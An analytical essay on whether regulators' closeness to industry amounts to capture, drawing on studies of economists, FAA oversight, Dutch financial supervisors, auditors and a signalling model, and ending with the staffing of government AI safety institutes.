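Even Joseph Stiglitz, a critic of Wall Street, reassured a financial firm. In 2002 he and two co-authors wrote a paper for Fannie Mae, the mortgage company, on the capital it had to hold against a severe shock. They put the chance of such a shock at well under one in 500,000, but the government had to take over Fannie Mae six years later.

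To look for bias more systematically, Zingales took the 150 most downloaded papers on executive pay from a large online archive. He dropped a few surveys and classified the remaining 144 papers by reading their abstracts. About 15 percent defended the level of executive pay or called it too low, while 21 percent called it too high. Papers in three leading economics journals, however, were about 55 percentage points more likely to defend executive pay than papers in the comparison group.

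This finding rests on very little evidence. Zingales's averages imply that only three of the 144 papers appeared in those journals, and the gap is roughly what we would see if two of those three defended pay. It also passed only the loosest of his tests of statistical significance. mathbabe's *quantitative analysis of regulatory capture* (2012) objected that editors may have preferred these papers because they were right. Zingales used downloads to allow for quality, but people also download papers because they are provocative.

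Finance journals showed no significant bias, although finance professors are probably the economists closest to the industry. Zingales suggests that these journals decide faster, which gives editors less power over authors. That is possible, but if contact with industry alone caused bias, we would expect to find it in finance journals.

His other comparisons use more of the sample. Papers with no author from a business school were less likely to defend pay levels and more likely to criticise them. The difference shrank but did not disappear when he accounted for Lucian Bebchuk, a law professor and prominent critic of executive pay who had co-written 7 percent of the papers. Papers that defended pay levels also received more citations than other papers with as many downloads.

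Zingales also used a regular survey of senior economists at elite universities. Those who had served on a corporate board were four times as likely as the others to reject the statement that typical chief executives earn more than they contribute. If the board members knew more about the subject, one might expect them to report more confidence in their answers, but they did not. They may have joined boards because they already held such views. Zingales replies that economists would not accept that excuse from a regulator, since it still means that the right opinions lead to better jobs. This is a fair reply if the charge is that careers reward certain beliefs, but it doesn't show that sitting on a board changed anybody's mind.

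All of this evidence concerns executive pay, so it doesn't show how good economists' advice on mortgages or derivatives was. Zingales himself points out that much of the finance industry disliked the theory of efficient markets, because it implies that most fund managers can't beat the market. The theory flourished after the University of Chicago gave researchers open access to share-price data. So at least one of the main ideas behind deregulation became popular for reasons other than industry favour. His evidence makes the expert consensus a somewhat weaker defence for regulators, but an official who relied on that consensus in 2003 was still being fairly reasonable.

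### What would separate honest error from cultural capture

If officials were just struggling with hard questions, their mistakes should have hurt banks about as often as they helped them. Before 2008 the mistakes mostly helped banks. All four federal banking agencies relaxed capital requirements for complex securities, and the SEC let large investment banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. But a sincere believer in free markets would also make mistakes that helped banks. Cases where free-market principles conflict with banks' interests, such as bank rescues or the entry of new competitors, are a better test. When Walmart applied to open a bank in 2005, existing banks objected, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation froze such applications the following year. That looks more like deference to bankers than faith in competition, but unions and many members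 of Congress also objected. Researchers do not seem to have compared such cases systematically.

Cultural capture also implies that officials give less weight to an argument when an outsider makes it. Jason and Susan Yackee's 2006 study came closest to testing this on real rules, using more than 30 American rulemakings and almost 1,700 comments. They found that agencies changed their final rules to suit business commenters but not other groups. But business groups may have sent better arguments or asked for smaller changes. In the OCC's case, consumer groups won an explicit ban on unfair and deceptive practices, though it largely built on guidance the agency had already issued. A cleaner test would give officials the same comment attributed to different groups.

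Finally, an official who moves into a bank's offices should come to see things more as the bank does, and the effect should fade after she leaves. The study of SEC reviewers who had worked for big audit firms found a similar pattern. They were worse at catching errors by their old firm's clients, but this effect faded over the years. The study did not measure their beliefs, however. Zingales's survey did measure beliefs, but it did not compare the same economists before and after they joined a board. Agencies that rotate examiners between banks could test this better by asking them the same questions before, during and after each posting.

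## Whether closeness to industry improves oversight

Rotating examiners between banks would limit how far they come to share a bank's outlook, but each move would also waste much of what the examiner had learnt about that bank. People who defend close relationships worry about losing this kind of knowledge. They argue that an official who trained alongside the people she oversees can understand what they are doing, and that people who trust her will tell her things they would hide from an adversary. On this view, a supervisor who is a little too sympathetic to the industry might still protect the public better than a stranger would.

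### What firms tell a regulator they trust

Reiss uses air safety as one of her main examples. Since 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let airlines and their staff report safety problems without being punished, except in narrow cases such as crimes. Between 1990 and 2009 it made such agreements with 73 carriers, and one scholar put the total number of reports at about 900,000. The FAA had only about 4,000 inspectors for all the planes in the United States, so it could not have found most of these problems itself.

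Reiss argues that the goal is to make flights safe, not to punish airlines, in response to the cynical view that the airlines had arranged to escape penalties. She also thinks good relations improve compliance, because firms that resent heavy enforcement tend to do the minimum. Fatal accidents had become much rarer since the 1960s, but Reiss doesn't attribute this to the reports, because many other things had changed too.

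The FAA also provides a counterexample. By 2007 many Southwest Airlines planes were flying in breach of an FAA safety order, and some had fatigue cracks. An FAA inspector had apparently raised the alarm as early as 2003, but the agency did not act, because its principal maintenance inspector had a close relationship with the airline's senior managers. FAA staff let the planes keep flying and even warned Southwest about upcoming inspections.

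Both cases involved a cosy relationship, but only the one at Southwest was personal, and it suppressed a warning that the FAA already had. The reporting programme relied on a promise to every participating airline, which an official who disliked airlines could have kept just as well. Airlines used the programme more after 2001, when the FAA guaranteed in a formal regulation that it would neither punish them for the reports nor release the reports to the public. The FAA's experience is therefore good evidence for offering firms immunity in return for candour, but much weaker evidence for having officials who identify with those firms.

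Shared training might help even if firms volunteer nothing. Reiss quotes Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite, who argued in 1992 that inspectors from the industry know its "tricks of the trade" and where to look for what firms hide. Former inspectors also take regulators' tricks to the industry, but Makkai and Braithwaite thought the government gained more from the exchange, since inspectors spend most of their time dealing with industry and few businesspeople spend much time dealing with inspectors. That is plausible, but inside knowledge doesn't always improve detection, as the SEC reviewers from big audit firms showed.

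### Where the industry knows most

Regulators depend most on firms when a subject is too complex to learn from the outside. McCarty (2013), in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, describes the choice American legislators faced after the financial crisis. Some reformers wanted to break up the big banks, while opponents wanted the government to stay out. Congress instead left the basic structure of finance alone and gave the agencies more capacity to monitor it, an approach that can work only if the agencies understand what they are monitoring.

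McCarty later built a formal model of this problem in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry*. In the model, the firm holds most of the knowledge about the effects of different policies, and the agency can learn only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself. A legislature must decide whether to give such an agency any power. The agency depends on the firm's cooperation whether or not its officials like the firm's employees.

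This explains why closeness might be necessary, but McCarty does not recommend it. Relying on industry expertise can tilt decisions towards the industry even if no regulator is corrupt or in awe of it, and Moss and Carpenter list him among the scholars who want agencies to cultivate diverse, independent experts. Weber (2012), in *Structural Reform as Antidote to Complexity Capture*, treats the dependence itself as a form of capture and prefers to change the structure of the industry.

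Bank regulation provides a test of the case for closeness, although not a very clean one. Seabrooke and Tsingou (2021), in *Revolving Doors in International Financial Governance*, traced the careers of 37 people who helped shape Basel II, the 2004 international standards on bank capital. Twenty-four of them had moved between policymaking, financial markets and academia. The 37 averaged 1.54 such moves, compared with 0.75 among 140 IMF staff who assessed countries' financial systems.

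A member of the Basel group defended this closeness in a 2009 interview. The official said that regulators could learn what needed regulating only from people in the market, and that they should stay one step behind the market to avoid hindering innovation, though it was difficult to make sure they fell no further behind.

The IMF also wanted people with market experience. In 2005 its board called it crucial to supplement the staff's skills with outside experts who could keep pace with markets. Staff who went on more than three missions had made an average of 1.13 career moves, well above the average for the whole group. This shows that the IMF valued such people, but not that they made better judgements.

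Basel II is a difficult case for the view that closeness improves oversight. It allowed large banks to use their own risk models with their supervisors' approval. Seabrooke and Tsingou conclude that the movement of people between jobs produced "intellectual capture", and they call this approach to risk a key cause of the 2007–2009 crisis. A former senior public official told them that whichever side is "the strongest, richest, most glamorous" captures the other, which closely resembles Kwak's account of status.

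But the careers don't prove that closeness caused the policy. The study left out many national regulators who represented only their own countries' positions, and who may have moved between jobs less often. There was also no similar agreement made by people without market experience to compare this one with. Since the models had academic support, a group of lifelong officials might have chosen them too.

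People in finance tend to think closeness helps. *Corrupt or Collaborative?* (2016), a CFA Institute report, drew on interviews with 73 people, including 22 regulators, who generally agreed that more interaction led to better regulation. Only one of them thought the industry could capture its regulators. But CFA Institute is an association of investment professionals, and if regulators and bankers shared an outlook, we would expect both to say their relationship was healthy. One interviewee did think capture came in cycles, with officials and financiers socialising while markets were calm and regulators overreacting after a crash. If this is right, regulators are friendliest with the industry before a crash, when their warnings would be most useful.

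### A worked example

A 1982 model by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel shows how a regulator who sympathizes with an industry could learn more from it. The model concerns "cheap talk", meaning claims that are free to make and that the listener cannot check.

Suppose an agency has to limit how much risk a bank may take, on a scale from 0 to 1. The right limit for the public is θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. Only the bank knows θ. If the agency sets the limit at a, the public loses (a − θ)², so large mistakes are much worse than small ones. The bank wants a limit 0.3 higher than θ, so its loss is (a − θ − 0.3)².

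The agency does not adopt any of the bank's preference for a higher limit. It asks the bank whether the right limit is low (below 0.5) or high (above 0.5). If it believed the answer, it would set the limit at 0.25 or 0.75, the middle of the range the bank names. But a bank for which the right limit is 0.3 wants 0.6, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so it answers "high". Every bank with a right limit above 0.2 gives the same answer.

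The agency realises this and takes "high" to mean anything from 0.2 to 1. It now sets the limit at 0.1 for banks that answer "low" and 0.6 for those that answer "high", but then every bank above 0.05 answers "high". If the agency adjusts again, every bank answers "high", and the agency learns nothing from the answer. No other way of dividing the scale works either. The agency can only set the limit at 0.5, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

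If the agency adopts half of the bank's preference for a higher limit, it wants a limit 0.15 above the right one and disagrees with the bank by only 0.15. The bank can then credibly tell the agency whether the right limit is below or above 0.2. If the bank says "low", the agency estimates the right limit at 0.1 and sets 0.25. If the bank says "high", the agency estimates 0.6 and sets 0.75. A bank whose right limit is exactly 0.2 wants 0.5, which is equally far from both. Banks with a lower right limit prefer 0.25 and those with a higher one prefer 0.75, so none has a reason to lie.

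The agency still doesn't know exactly where the right limit falls within each range. A range of width w adds w³/12 to the average loss, because the average squared error within it is w²/12 and the right limit falls there with probability w. The agency also sets every limit 0.15 too high on average, which adds 0.15². The total is

(0.2³ + 0.8³)/12 + 0.15² ≈ 0.043 + 0.023 ≈ 0.066

This is better than 0.083. The public gains more from the information than it loses from the agency's sympathy.

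If the agency fully adopts the bank's preference, the bank has no reason to mislead it and reveals θ. The agency then sets the limit at θ + 0.3, and the public loses 0.3², or 0.090, whatever the value of θ. This is more than the public loses when the agency knows nothing about θ.

A very small amount of sympathy doesn't help either. If the agency adopts less than 0.05 of the 0.3, the bank still has too much reason to exaggerate, so the agency becomes biased without gaining any information. The result also depends on the initial gap between the bank's interests and the public's. The table gives the average public loss for three such gaps, assuming the two sides reach the most informative pattern of reports available.

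| Gap between bank and public | Agency adopts none | Adopts half | Adopts all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.090 |
| 0.6 | 0.083 | 0.173 | 0.360 |

If a bank's interests differ only slightly from the public's, the agency should take the bank's side completely, because the truthful information it gains is worth more than the small bias. If they differ greatly, any sympathy for the bank does harm. The case for closeness therefore assumes that the industry already wants something fairly near the public interest, which is inconsistent with claiming that the industry will behave dangerously unless somebody restrains it.

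The agency may have better ways to get the same benefit. If it stays unsympathetic but has a test that shows whether the right limit is above or below 0.5, its average loss falls to about 0.021, far below anything it could achieve through sympathy with a gap of 0.3. It could also let the bank choose its own limit, up to 0.7. The bank would use some of what it knows when choosing, and the average loss would be 0.054. However, the agency would have to keep to this rule even after the bank's choice showed that a lower limit would be better.

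Another assumption of the model is that a sympathetic agency knows exactly how far to believe the bank, and that sympathy changes only the agency's goals. Kwak is more worried about misplaced trust, which would give the bank more influence but no more reason to be honest. The agency could then become biased toward the bank without learning anything more from it.

### Scientists who judge their own field

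Economists have tried to measure both the information and the bias that closeness brings in science, where researchers often judge the work of people they know. Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) studied nearly 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Committees of scientists score the applications. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

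Good scientists get more citations, so a simple comparison would confuse favouritism with merit. Li therefore compared applicants cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent committee members, who have more influence than temporary ones. She also needed to know how good the rejected proposals were. NIH applicants usually have substantial early results, which they tend to publish whether or not they win the grant, so she measured quality by the citations to closely related papers that came out soon afterwards.

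Li found that reviewers' ties to applicants brought both bias and expertise. With quality held constant, each additional permanent committee member who had cited an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by about 2.2 percent, roughly the same effect as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality. But committees were also better at telling strong proposals from weak ones when permanent members knew the area. Li estimated that the ties improved the quality of funded research by about 2 to 3 percent overall, so strictly impartial reviewers would probably have chosen slightly worse projects.

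Raymond Fisman and three co-authors (2018) reached a much less favourable result in *Social Ties and Favoritism in Chinese Science*. They studied elections to China's academies of sciences and engineering, whose existing members choose the new ones. Candidates from the same hometown as a selection committee member were 39 percent more likely to win. The whole advantage came from the stage when the committee met in person.

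Fisman and his co-authors found that winners who shared a hometown with a committee member were only half as likely as other winners to have a high-impact publication. If the shared hometown had helped committee members spot talent that others had missed, these winners should have been at least as good as the rest. The favouritism was probably expensive too, because membership was associated with an extra $9.5 million a year in funding for a new member's institution.

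The two results differ largely because the ties provided different information. A reviewer who has cited a scientist's papers has usually learnt something about that scientist's field, but people learn little about engineering from growing up in the same city. The NIH also excludes reviewers with obvious conflicts of interest, such as recent collaborators. Li therefore measured the effects of fairly mild ties, and she did not test whether close friends would have judged as well.

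Neither study is about regulators, who deal with firms that have far more money at stake than most grant applicants. Work in a fashionable field may also be cited more than it deserves, which would make the field's members look better at judging one another than they are. Still, the comparison suggests separating the effects of an examiner's years on a trading floor from those of her friendship with the head trader. The experience may help her understand the bank's positions, while the friendship may only make her reluctant to criticise them.

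### When the information outweighs the bias

Closeness is worthwhile if the mistakes an official avoids by knowing more are worse than those she makes by leaning towards the firm. In the example with a gap of 0.3, when the official adopts half of the bank's preference, better information reduces the loss from mistakes by about 0.040 and bias increases it by about 0.023. Real agencies can't measure either effect this precisely, but Reiss suggests conditions that should make closeness more or less worthwhile.

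The benefits of closeness are greatest when the agency can't get the information any other way. But that is also when the agency can't easily check whether the firm is lying, so Reiss thinks somebody outside the agency should watch it closely. She expects closeness to help more when the lowest or highest ranks of a firm hold the information. Ordinary staff may suffer if something goes wrong, and top executives fear scandals, but middle managers are often under pressure to get results and have more reason to hide any shortcuts they take.

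She also contrasts the FAA with the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling and collected royalties from oil companies. Investigators found that staff in its royalty programme had accepted meals, drinks and lodging from the industry, and that some had abused alcohol and drugs at industry parties. Few people outside Washington and the oil business had heard of the agency. The FAA and the airlines both face harsh publicity after a crash, so they have reason to solve the problem together.

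The difference in publicity is only part of the explanation. Airlines lose customers when planes crash, and their pilots may die, so they already want much of what the FAA wants. By contrast, an oil company keeps every dollar of royalties it avoids paying. The gap between the firm's interests and the public's, listed in the table, is therefore smaller in air safety, so closeness to industry would work better there than in royalty collection even if newspapers covered both equally.

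Reiss is right that closeness to industry should be compared with the realistic alternative. An agency with too few staff to inspect properly may learn more from a friendly industry than from a hostile one, and an agency that needs rare skills may have to hire from the firms it oversees, as public institutes that test AI systems often do. But these are partly reasons to give agencies more staff and better tests. Reiss doubts that Congress will pay for them, and she presents her article as a proposal for research, with no new data.

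A bank regulator could adapt Li's method to test the claim. It would record which examiners had worked at a bank or had friends there, then compare their ratings with what later happened to the bank. Examiners with ties might give higher ratings on average and still be better at identifying which banks would fail. In that case, the regulator might be able to use their knowledge and correct for their leniency. If their ratings were higher but no better at predicting failure, the ties would be adding bias without useful information.

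## What surveys and experiments find about identification with industry

Job histories and citations are only indirect signs of attachment to an industry. An official who spent ten years at a bank may have been glad to leave, and one who never worked in finance may wish she had. The SSRC notes that culture is hard to measure as a simple variable, but researchers can measure one part of it, social identification, by asking people how far they consider a group part of who they are. A few researchers have asked inspectors and auditors of companies such questions.

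### Asking supervisors whether they say "we"

The most direct test comes from the Netherlands, where the central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, supervises the financial health of banks, insurers and pension funds, and the Autoriteit Financiële Markten supervises how firms and markets behave. About half of the supervisors at the two agencies had come from the industry.

In *I just cannot get you out of my head*, Veltrop and de Haan (2014), who both worked at the central bank, sent an anonymous electronic questionnaire to all staff who supervised financial firms at the two agencies. They analysed 254 replies but do not report a response rate, so readers cannot tell how well the respondents represent those who didn't reply.

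To measure identification with finance, the researchers adapted a six-item scale from a 1992 study of college alumni. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One statement was "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult", and another was about usually saying "we" rather than "they" when talking about the sector. Four more items, such as "Being a supervisor is an important part of who I am", measured professional identification, meaning identification with the supervisor's own profession.

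The average score was 3.22 for finance, 4.47 for the profession and 4.83 for the respondent's own agency. Since 4 is the midpoint, the typical supervisor mildly disagreed that she was part of the financial sector. If the osmosis Buiter describes was occurring in these agencies, it had little effect on most of the staff.

Veltrop and de Haan expected respondents' loyalty to finance to compete with their loyalty to the supervisory agency. Statistical checks confirmed that respondents treated the two sets of questions as different subjects, but the two scores rose together, with a correlation of 0.40. Identification with the agency also predicted identification with finance better than years spent working in finance did. Some people may identify with every group they deal with, and the study used identification with the agency to control for this.

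The question's wording may also have affected the answers. A supervisor could take criticism of the banks personally because it raises doubts about her own supervision. Her answer would then reflect pride in her work more than identification with bankers.

### From a job in finance to weaker performance

The study tested whether years in finance make a supervisor identify with the sector, and whether that identification makes her worse at her job.

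Veltrop and de Haan's respondents had spent an average of 4.9 years in finance before they became supervisors. The correlation between those years and identification with finance was 0.17. After controlling for the agency, length of service and identification with the agency, Veltrop and de Haan found that a supervisor with 6.4 more years in finance (one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread) scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on identification with finance.

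The second link was −0.17, according to their table. Their text gives it as .18 and leaves out the minus sign. The effect of the whole chain is the product of the two links:

0.18 × (−0.17) ≈ −0.03

To judge how reliable this effect was, they redrew their sample 5,000 times and recalculated it each time. The 95 percent interval ran from −0.07 to −0.01 in their table, but to −0.02 in their text. Both versions exclude zero.

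They then allowed the second link to vary with professional identification. Write P for a supervisor's professional identification, counted in standard deviations above or below the average. The second link becomes

−0.20 + 0.17P

The link is −0.37 for a supervisor one standard deviation below the average (P = −1) and −0.03 for a supervisor one standard deviation above it. The table shows the effect of the whole chain in each case.

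| Supervisors | Link from identification to performance | Effect of the whole chain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 | −0.03 | −0.07 to −0.01 |
| Weak professional identification | −0.37 | −0.07 | −0.14 to −0.02 |
| Strong professional identification | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.04 to 0.02 |

So among supervisors who strongly identified with their profession, the study could not distinguish the effect from zero.

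All of these effects are small. Through this chain, an extra 6.4 years in finance lowered the performance score by about 0.02 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.05 points for supervisors with weak professional identification. Identification itself had a larger effect. Among those supervisors, scoring one point higher on identification with finance went with a performance score about a quarter of a point lower.

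An agency would therefore learn fairly little from staff CVs about who identifies with bankers. The survey also did not find that recruits from finance were worse supervisors overall. The correlation between years in finance and performance was −0.10, too weak to rule out chance.

### What the performance score measured

The survey was anonymous, so Veltrop and de Haan could not match respondents to their managers' assessments. Instead, they asked each supervisor to guess how her boss would rate her on statements such as "adequately completes assigned duties". The average answer was 6.06 out of 7, so most supervisors thought their boss was very pleased with them.

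As a check, respondents also reported their last formal evaluation, although several refused. The correlation between this evaluation and the measure on which the whole result depends was only 0.17, so the two shared about 3 percent of their variation. The formal evaluation was broader, so a perfect match was unlikely, but a correlation this low is weak support for the main measure.

Even an accurate guess would not measure leniency, which means treating one firm more mildly than another on the same facts. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors felt pressure from above to reduce the burden on banks. An examiner in such an agency could get a top rating for being gentle, and another who was hard on banks could get a poor one because her reports were always late. Veltrop and de Haan write that supervisors from finance are more lenient, but their survey did not measure how anyone had treated a bank.

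There is also a statistical puzzle. The plain correlation between identification with finance and performance was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The −0.17 appears only after the researchers take professional identification into account. With just these three variables, the calculation is

(−0.05 − 0.22 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.40²) ≈ −0.16

Professional identification correlates with performance at 0.22, and the two kinds of identification correlate with each other at 0.40. Veltrop and de Haan report that their results barely changed when they removed the control variables, but professional identification was not one of those controls.

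Adjusting for attachment to supervising is legitimate, because if people who identify readily with any group tend to be good employees, their good performance could hide the harm that comes from identifying with banks. But after the adjustment, the result is about supervisors who felt closer to finance than their attachment to supervising would predict. Some of them may have done worse because they would rather have worked at a bank and did their duties half-heartedly, which would produce the same pattern without favouring any bank.

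The order of events is also uncertain, because each respondent answered only once. A supervisor whose boss thinks poorly of her may lose her attachment to the agency and start to identify more with the people she meets at banks.

Veltrop and de Haan tried to deal with this by using years in finance as a stand-in for identification, since those years came before the performance they were measuring. That works only if those years affect performance only through identification. But people also learn how banks operate during that time, and those who leave for a public agency are probably unusual to begin with.

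They defend the finding about professional identification separately, arguing that when people answer every question on one form, their mood or style of answering can create a false link between two scores but can't easily make that link stronger for one group than for another. This is correct, but it doesn't rule out a problem with the performance scale. Supervisors with strong professional identification also gave themselves higher performance scores, and on a scale where the average is already 6.06, they had less room to differ from one another. That could explain some of the apparent protection.

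### Whether identification fades

Veltrop and de Haan conclude that supervisors' identification with finance does not fade during their service. It may even grow, since longer-serving supervisors in their data identified slightly more with the sector (a coefficient of 0.14, statistically significant). In their discussion, however, Veltrop and de Haan treat length of service as having no effect.

In the McCombs School of Business summary, by contrast, SEC reviewers' bias towards their old audit firms faded with time. Both findings could well be true, because loyalty to old colleagues may fade while a general sense of belonging to finance grows. The SEC reviewers favoured one former employer, whose staff were no longer their colleagues, whereas the Dutch questions were about the whole financial sector, which supervisors deal with every week.

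Neither pattern is firmly established. The Dutch comparison is between different supervisors, not the same ones over time, and those who never came to identify with the financial sector may have left for other work. Their departure would make the remaining veterans look more attached to the sector.

### Measuring leniency itself

*Supervising Your In-Group?*, a later paper by Veltrop and several colleagues, addressed the biggest gap in the 2014 study by measuring leniency. It combined an experiment with a survey of supervisors at two Dutch agencies. Supervisors who identified with the financial sector were more lenient. Earlier experience in finance contributed to leniency by strengthening this identification, but this indirect effect was weaker among supervisors with a strong professional identity.

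The pattern matches the earlier one. It also concerns the behaviour that the theory of cultural capture is about, so it is much more relevant than a guess at the boss's opinion. But it is not an independent replication, because both results come from the same country and the same lead researcher.

Researchers also can't randomly assign supervisors a long-standing attachment to finance. People who identify with the sector may believe, for defensible reasons, that light supervision works better. That belief could make them lenient regardless of how they felt about bankers, so an experiment would need to measure it separately.

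### Nursing-home inspectors and the jobs they hoped for

Identification may also come from an official's plans more than from her past. Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, surveyed Australian nursing-home inspectors and found that capture was not a single attitude. It had three forms, which the data showed to be distinct:

- identification with the industry
- sympathy with the particular problems that homes faced in meeting the standards
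- a lack of toughness about enforcement

An inspector may feel sorry for a home that can't recruit enough nurses but not see herself as one of its managers. She may also identify with the industry and therefore be angrier with an owner who disgraces it. The Dutch identification scale covered only the first of the three forms, so a supervisor's score on it would not indicate how sympathetic or tough she was.

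Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough, but past jobs did not predict whether inspectors identified with the industry or sympathised with its problems. Inspectors who hoped for a job in the industry were more likely to do both.

That is close to the reverse of the Dutch result. Veltrop and de Haan acknowledge that they studied only one direction of the revolving door, from industry into supervision. If supervisors who came from banks are also the most likely to want to return, as Adolph argued about central bankers, part of the 0.17 correlation may reflect ambition. Economists who favour explanations based on career incentives would expect this.

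But the Australian finding doesn't settle the matter in their favour. An inspector who already identifies with an industry will naturally think of working there, so the hope of a job may result from identification rather than cause it. Each could also cause the other, since an inspector who plans to become a manager may come to see the homes' complaints as her own.

The nursing-home study also extends the evidence beyond finance. Nursing homes have little of Wall Street's prestige, yet identification with the industry emerged as a distinct form of capture among their inspectors. High status may therefore make identification more likely without being necessary for it. However, all three forms of capture in the study are attitudes, and an inspector who favours toughness on a questionnaire may still avoid confrontation during an inspection.

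### Auditors and their clients

Auditors face a sharper version of the same problem, because the company whose accounts they check usually pays them. Accounting researchers have studied this closely. In 2000 the Independence Standards Board, an American body that set rules for auditors, named familiarity with the client as one of five threats to their independence. Bamber and Iyer (2007), in *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*, point out that an auditor who is unfamiliar with a client can't understand its business. They therefore studied identification with the client as something distinct from familiarity.

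In *Client identification and client commitment in a privately held client setting*, Herda and Lavelle later distinguished identifying with a client, or feeling at one with it, from being committed to it. They found that the two attitudes had opposite effects on auditors' objectivity. Since researchers in this field generally treat identification as the threat, the finding suggests that an auditor can care about serving a client well without becoming lenient toward it. It also gives some support to defenders of close relationships, such as Reiss, because it implies that an agency can have examiners who are neither hostile to firms nor convinced that they belong to them.

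Clients can also affect an auditor's judgement in ways other than identification. Neidermeyer (2017) and two co-authors surveyed 198 practising auditors in Sweden about "transformational" leadership, which inspires people to follow a leader's vision. Auditors who saw this quality in a client's leaders were less objective, and identification with the client accounted for only part of the effect.

The remainder could be awe of an impressive person, which would fit Kwak's argument about status, or a reasonable inference, since a company with excellent leaders may well have better accounts. A supervisor could also be charmed by a bank's chief executive without ever saying "we" about banks, and the Dutch questionnaire would not have detected this.

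Auditors are an imperfect comparison for supervisors, because an auditor who annoys a client can lose the account, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. An auditor who seems to identify with a client may therefore have a commercial motive that few public officials share.

### Whether professional identity protects judgement

The most hopeful finding in the Dutch surveys is that supervisors who strongly identify with their own profession seem to resist the financial industry's influence. Bauer (2011), in a dissertation on auditors' judgement, took up earlier suggestions that a strong professional identity might similarly offset identification with a client. He argued from social identity theory that it would do so only when salient, meaning active in the auditor's mind as she makes the decision. Other scholars had suggested that auditors' professional identity had become less salient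 in recent years.

Veltrop and de Haan's four items measure how strong a professional identity is, but not when it is active. A supervisor might give every item a 7 at her own desk but think much less about her profession in her third month of working among bankers at a bank.

A strong professional self-image could even do harm. Cambridge Judge Business School's *The dark side to professionalism* (2022) summarises an argument by Sunita Sah, who studies conflicts of interest. She thinks that people with a high opinion of their own professionalism often have a shallow idea of what it involves, which makes them more vulnerable to such conflicts. An official who is certain that her professionalism protects her from influence has little reason to guard against it.

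Sah and the Dutch researchers could both be right, because feeling solidarity with other supervisors is different from thinking oneself immune to influence. But researchers will have trouble telling careful professionals from complacent ones with a self-report questionnaire.

Records of real inspections avoid some of these problems. Park, Lee and Hahl (2025), in *Mitigating ingroup bias in regulatory firms*, studied a private organisation with the authority to enforce rules. They argue that inspectors place unwarranted trust in clients who share a noticeable characteristic with them, and so inspect those clients less stringently. They also argue that professionalism, which they define by an inspector's engagement with the profession, can reduce this bias. Their emphasis on trust is close to Kwak's view that identification affects whom regulators believe more than whom they want to help.

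The researchers measured stringency by the length of the inspection. Carnegie Mellon University acknowledges in its summary of the study that longer inspections may not be more stringent or effective in every setting. An inspector who has something in common with a client might finish sooner because the two communicate easily, or because she already knows where the problems are likely to be. Data on whether the shorter inspections missed more violations would help rule this out.

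Anwari and Souza Monteiro (2026) registered a plan in August 2026 for an experiment on that question, *Ingroup Bias in Regulatory Enforcement and Implications for Food Integrity*. They will assign participants to colour groups and give some the role of food standards inspector. Only some inspectors will receive a reminder to be professionally impartial. The researchers also plan to explore how inspectors change their monitoring after they catch a member of their own group or the other group breaking the rules, and whether uneven monitoring lets more violations go undetected.

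The researchers control who gets the reminder, so they can test whether it changes behaviour, which a survey of existing attitudes cannot do. But the reminder will only have to overcome a very new loyalty, so one that works on someone who joined the blue group that morning may have much less effect on a supervisor who spent ten years at a bank.

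## Government AI safety institutes and the researchers they share with AI companies

Governments recruit many of the people who test advanced AI models from the research community that builds those models. Veltrop and de Haan asked Dutch supervisors whether they say "we" or "they" about finance, but nobody seems to have asked these testers the same question about AI companies. The evidence on whether they share the companies' outlook comes from the testers' careers, joint research and published findings.

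### What the institutes do

The British government founded the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), originally called the AI Safety Institute, within its science ministry in November 2023. Its first published results, in May 2024, covered cyber security, biology and chemistry, models' ability to act on their own, and the strength of developers' safeguards, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. AISI has since studied how AI persuades people and how far freely downloadable models lag behind the best closed ones at hacking. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI's tests of unreleased models with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. AISI's budget is about £66 million a year, according to Mint's opinion piece *AI oversight*.

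The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and later the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

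Both institutes test AI models and give advice, but neither licenses models, and companies can release a model whatever the tests find. AISI can't compel a company to share a model for testing. In October 2026 the British government promised stronger protection against AI threats, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers. Whitford (2026) calls the US centre "non-regulatory" in *US AI standards director Chris Fall departs after brief tenure*.

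A lenient bank examiner can give a bank a rating it doesn't deserve, but an AI tester has no such rating to give, so her leniency matters only if someone with power relies on her. Ministers do rely on such testers. When the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that AI could outpace human control, he was citing a letter from AISI. Showing capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense would therefore require tracing the industry's influence through the institute's advice to a policy decision.

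### Where the staff came from

The careers of some of the best-known figures show how much the institutes and the companies overlap.

| Person | Role | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | UK chief scientist | OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Jade Leung | UK chief technology officer until September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Christopher Summerfield | UK research director | Google DeepMind, Oxford University |
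| Paul Christiano | US head of AI safety | OpenAI, Alignment Research Center |
| Elizabeth Kelly | First US director | White House |
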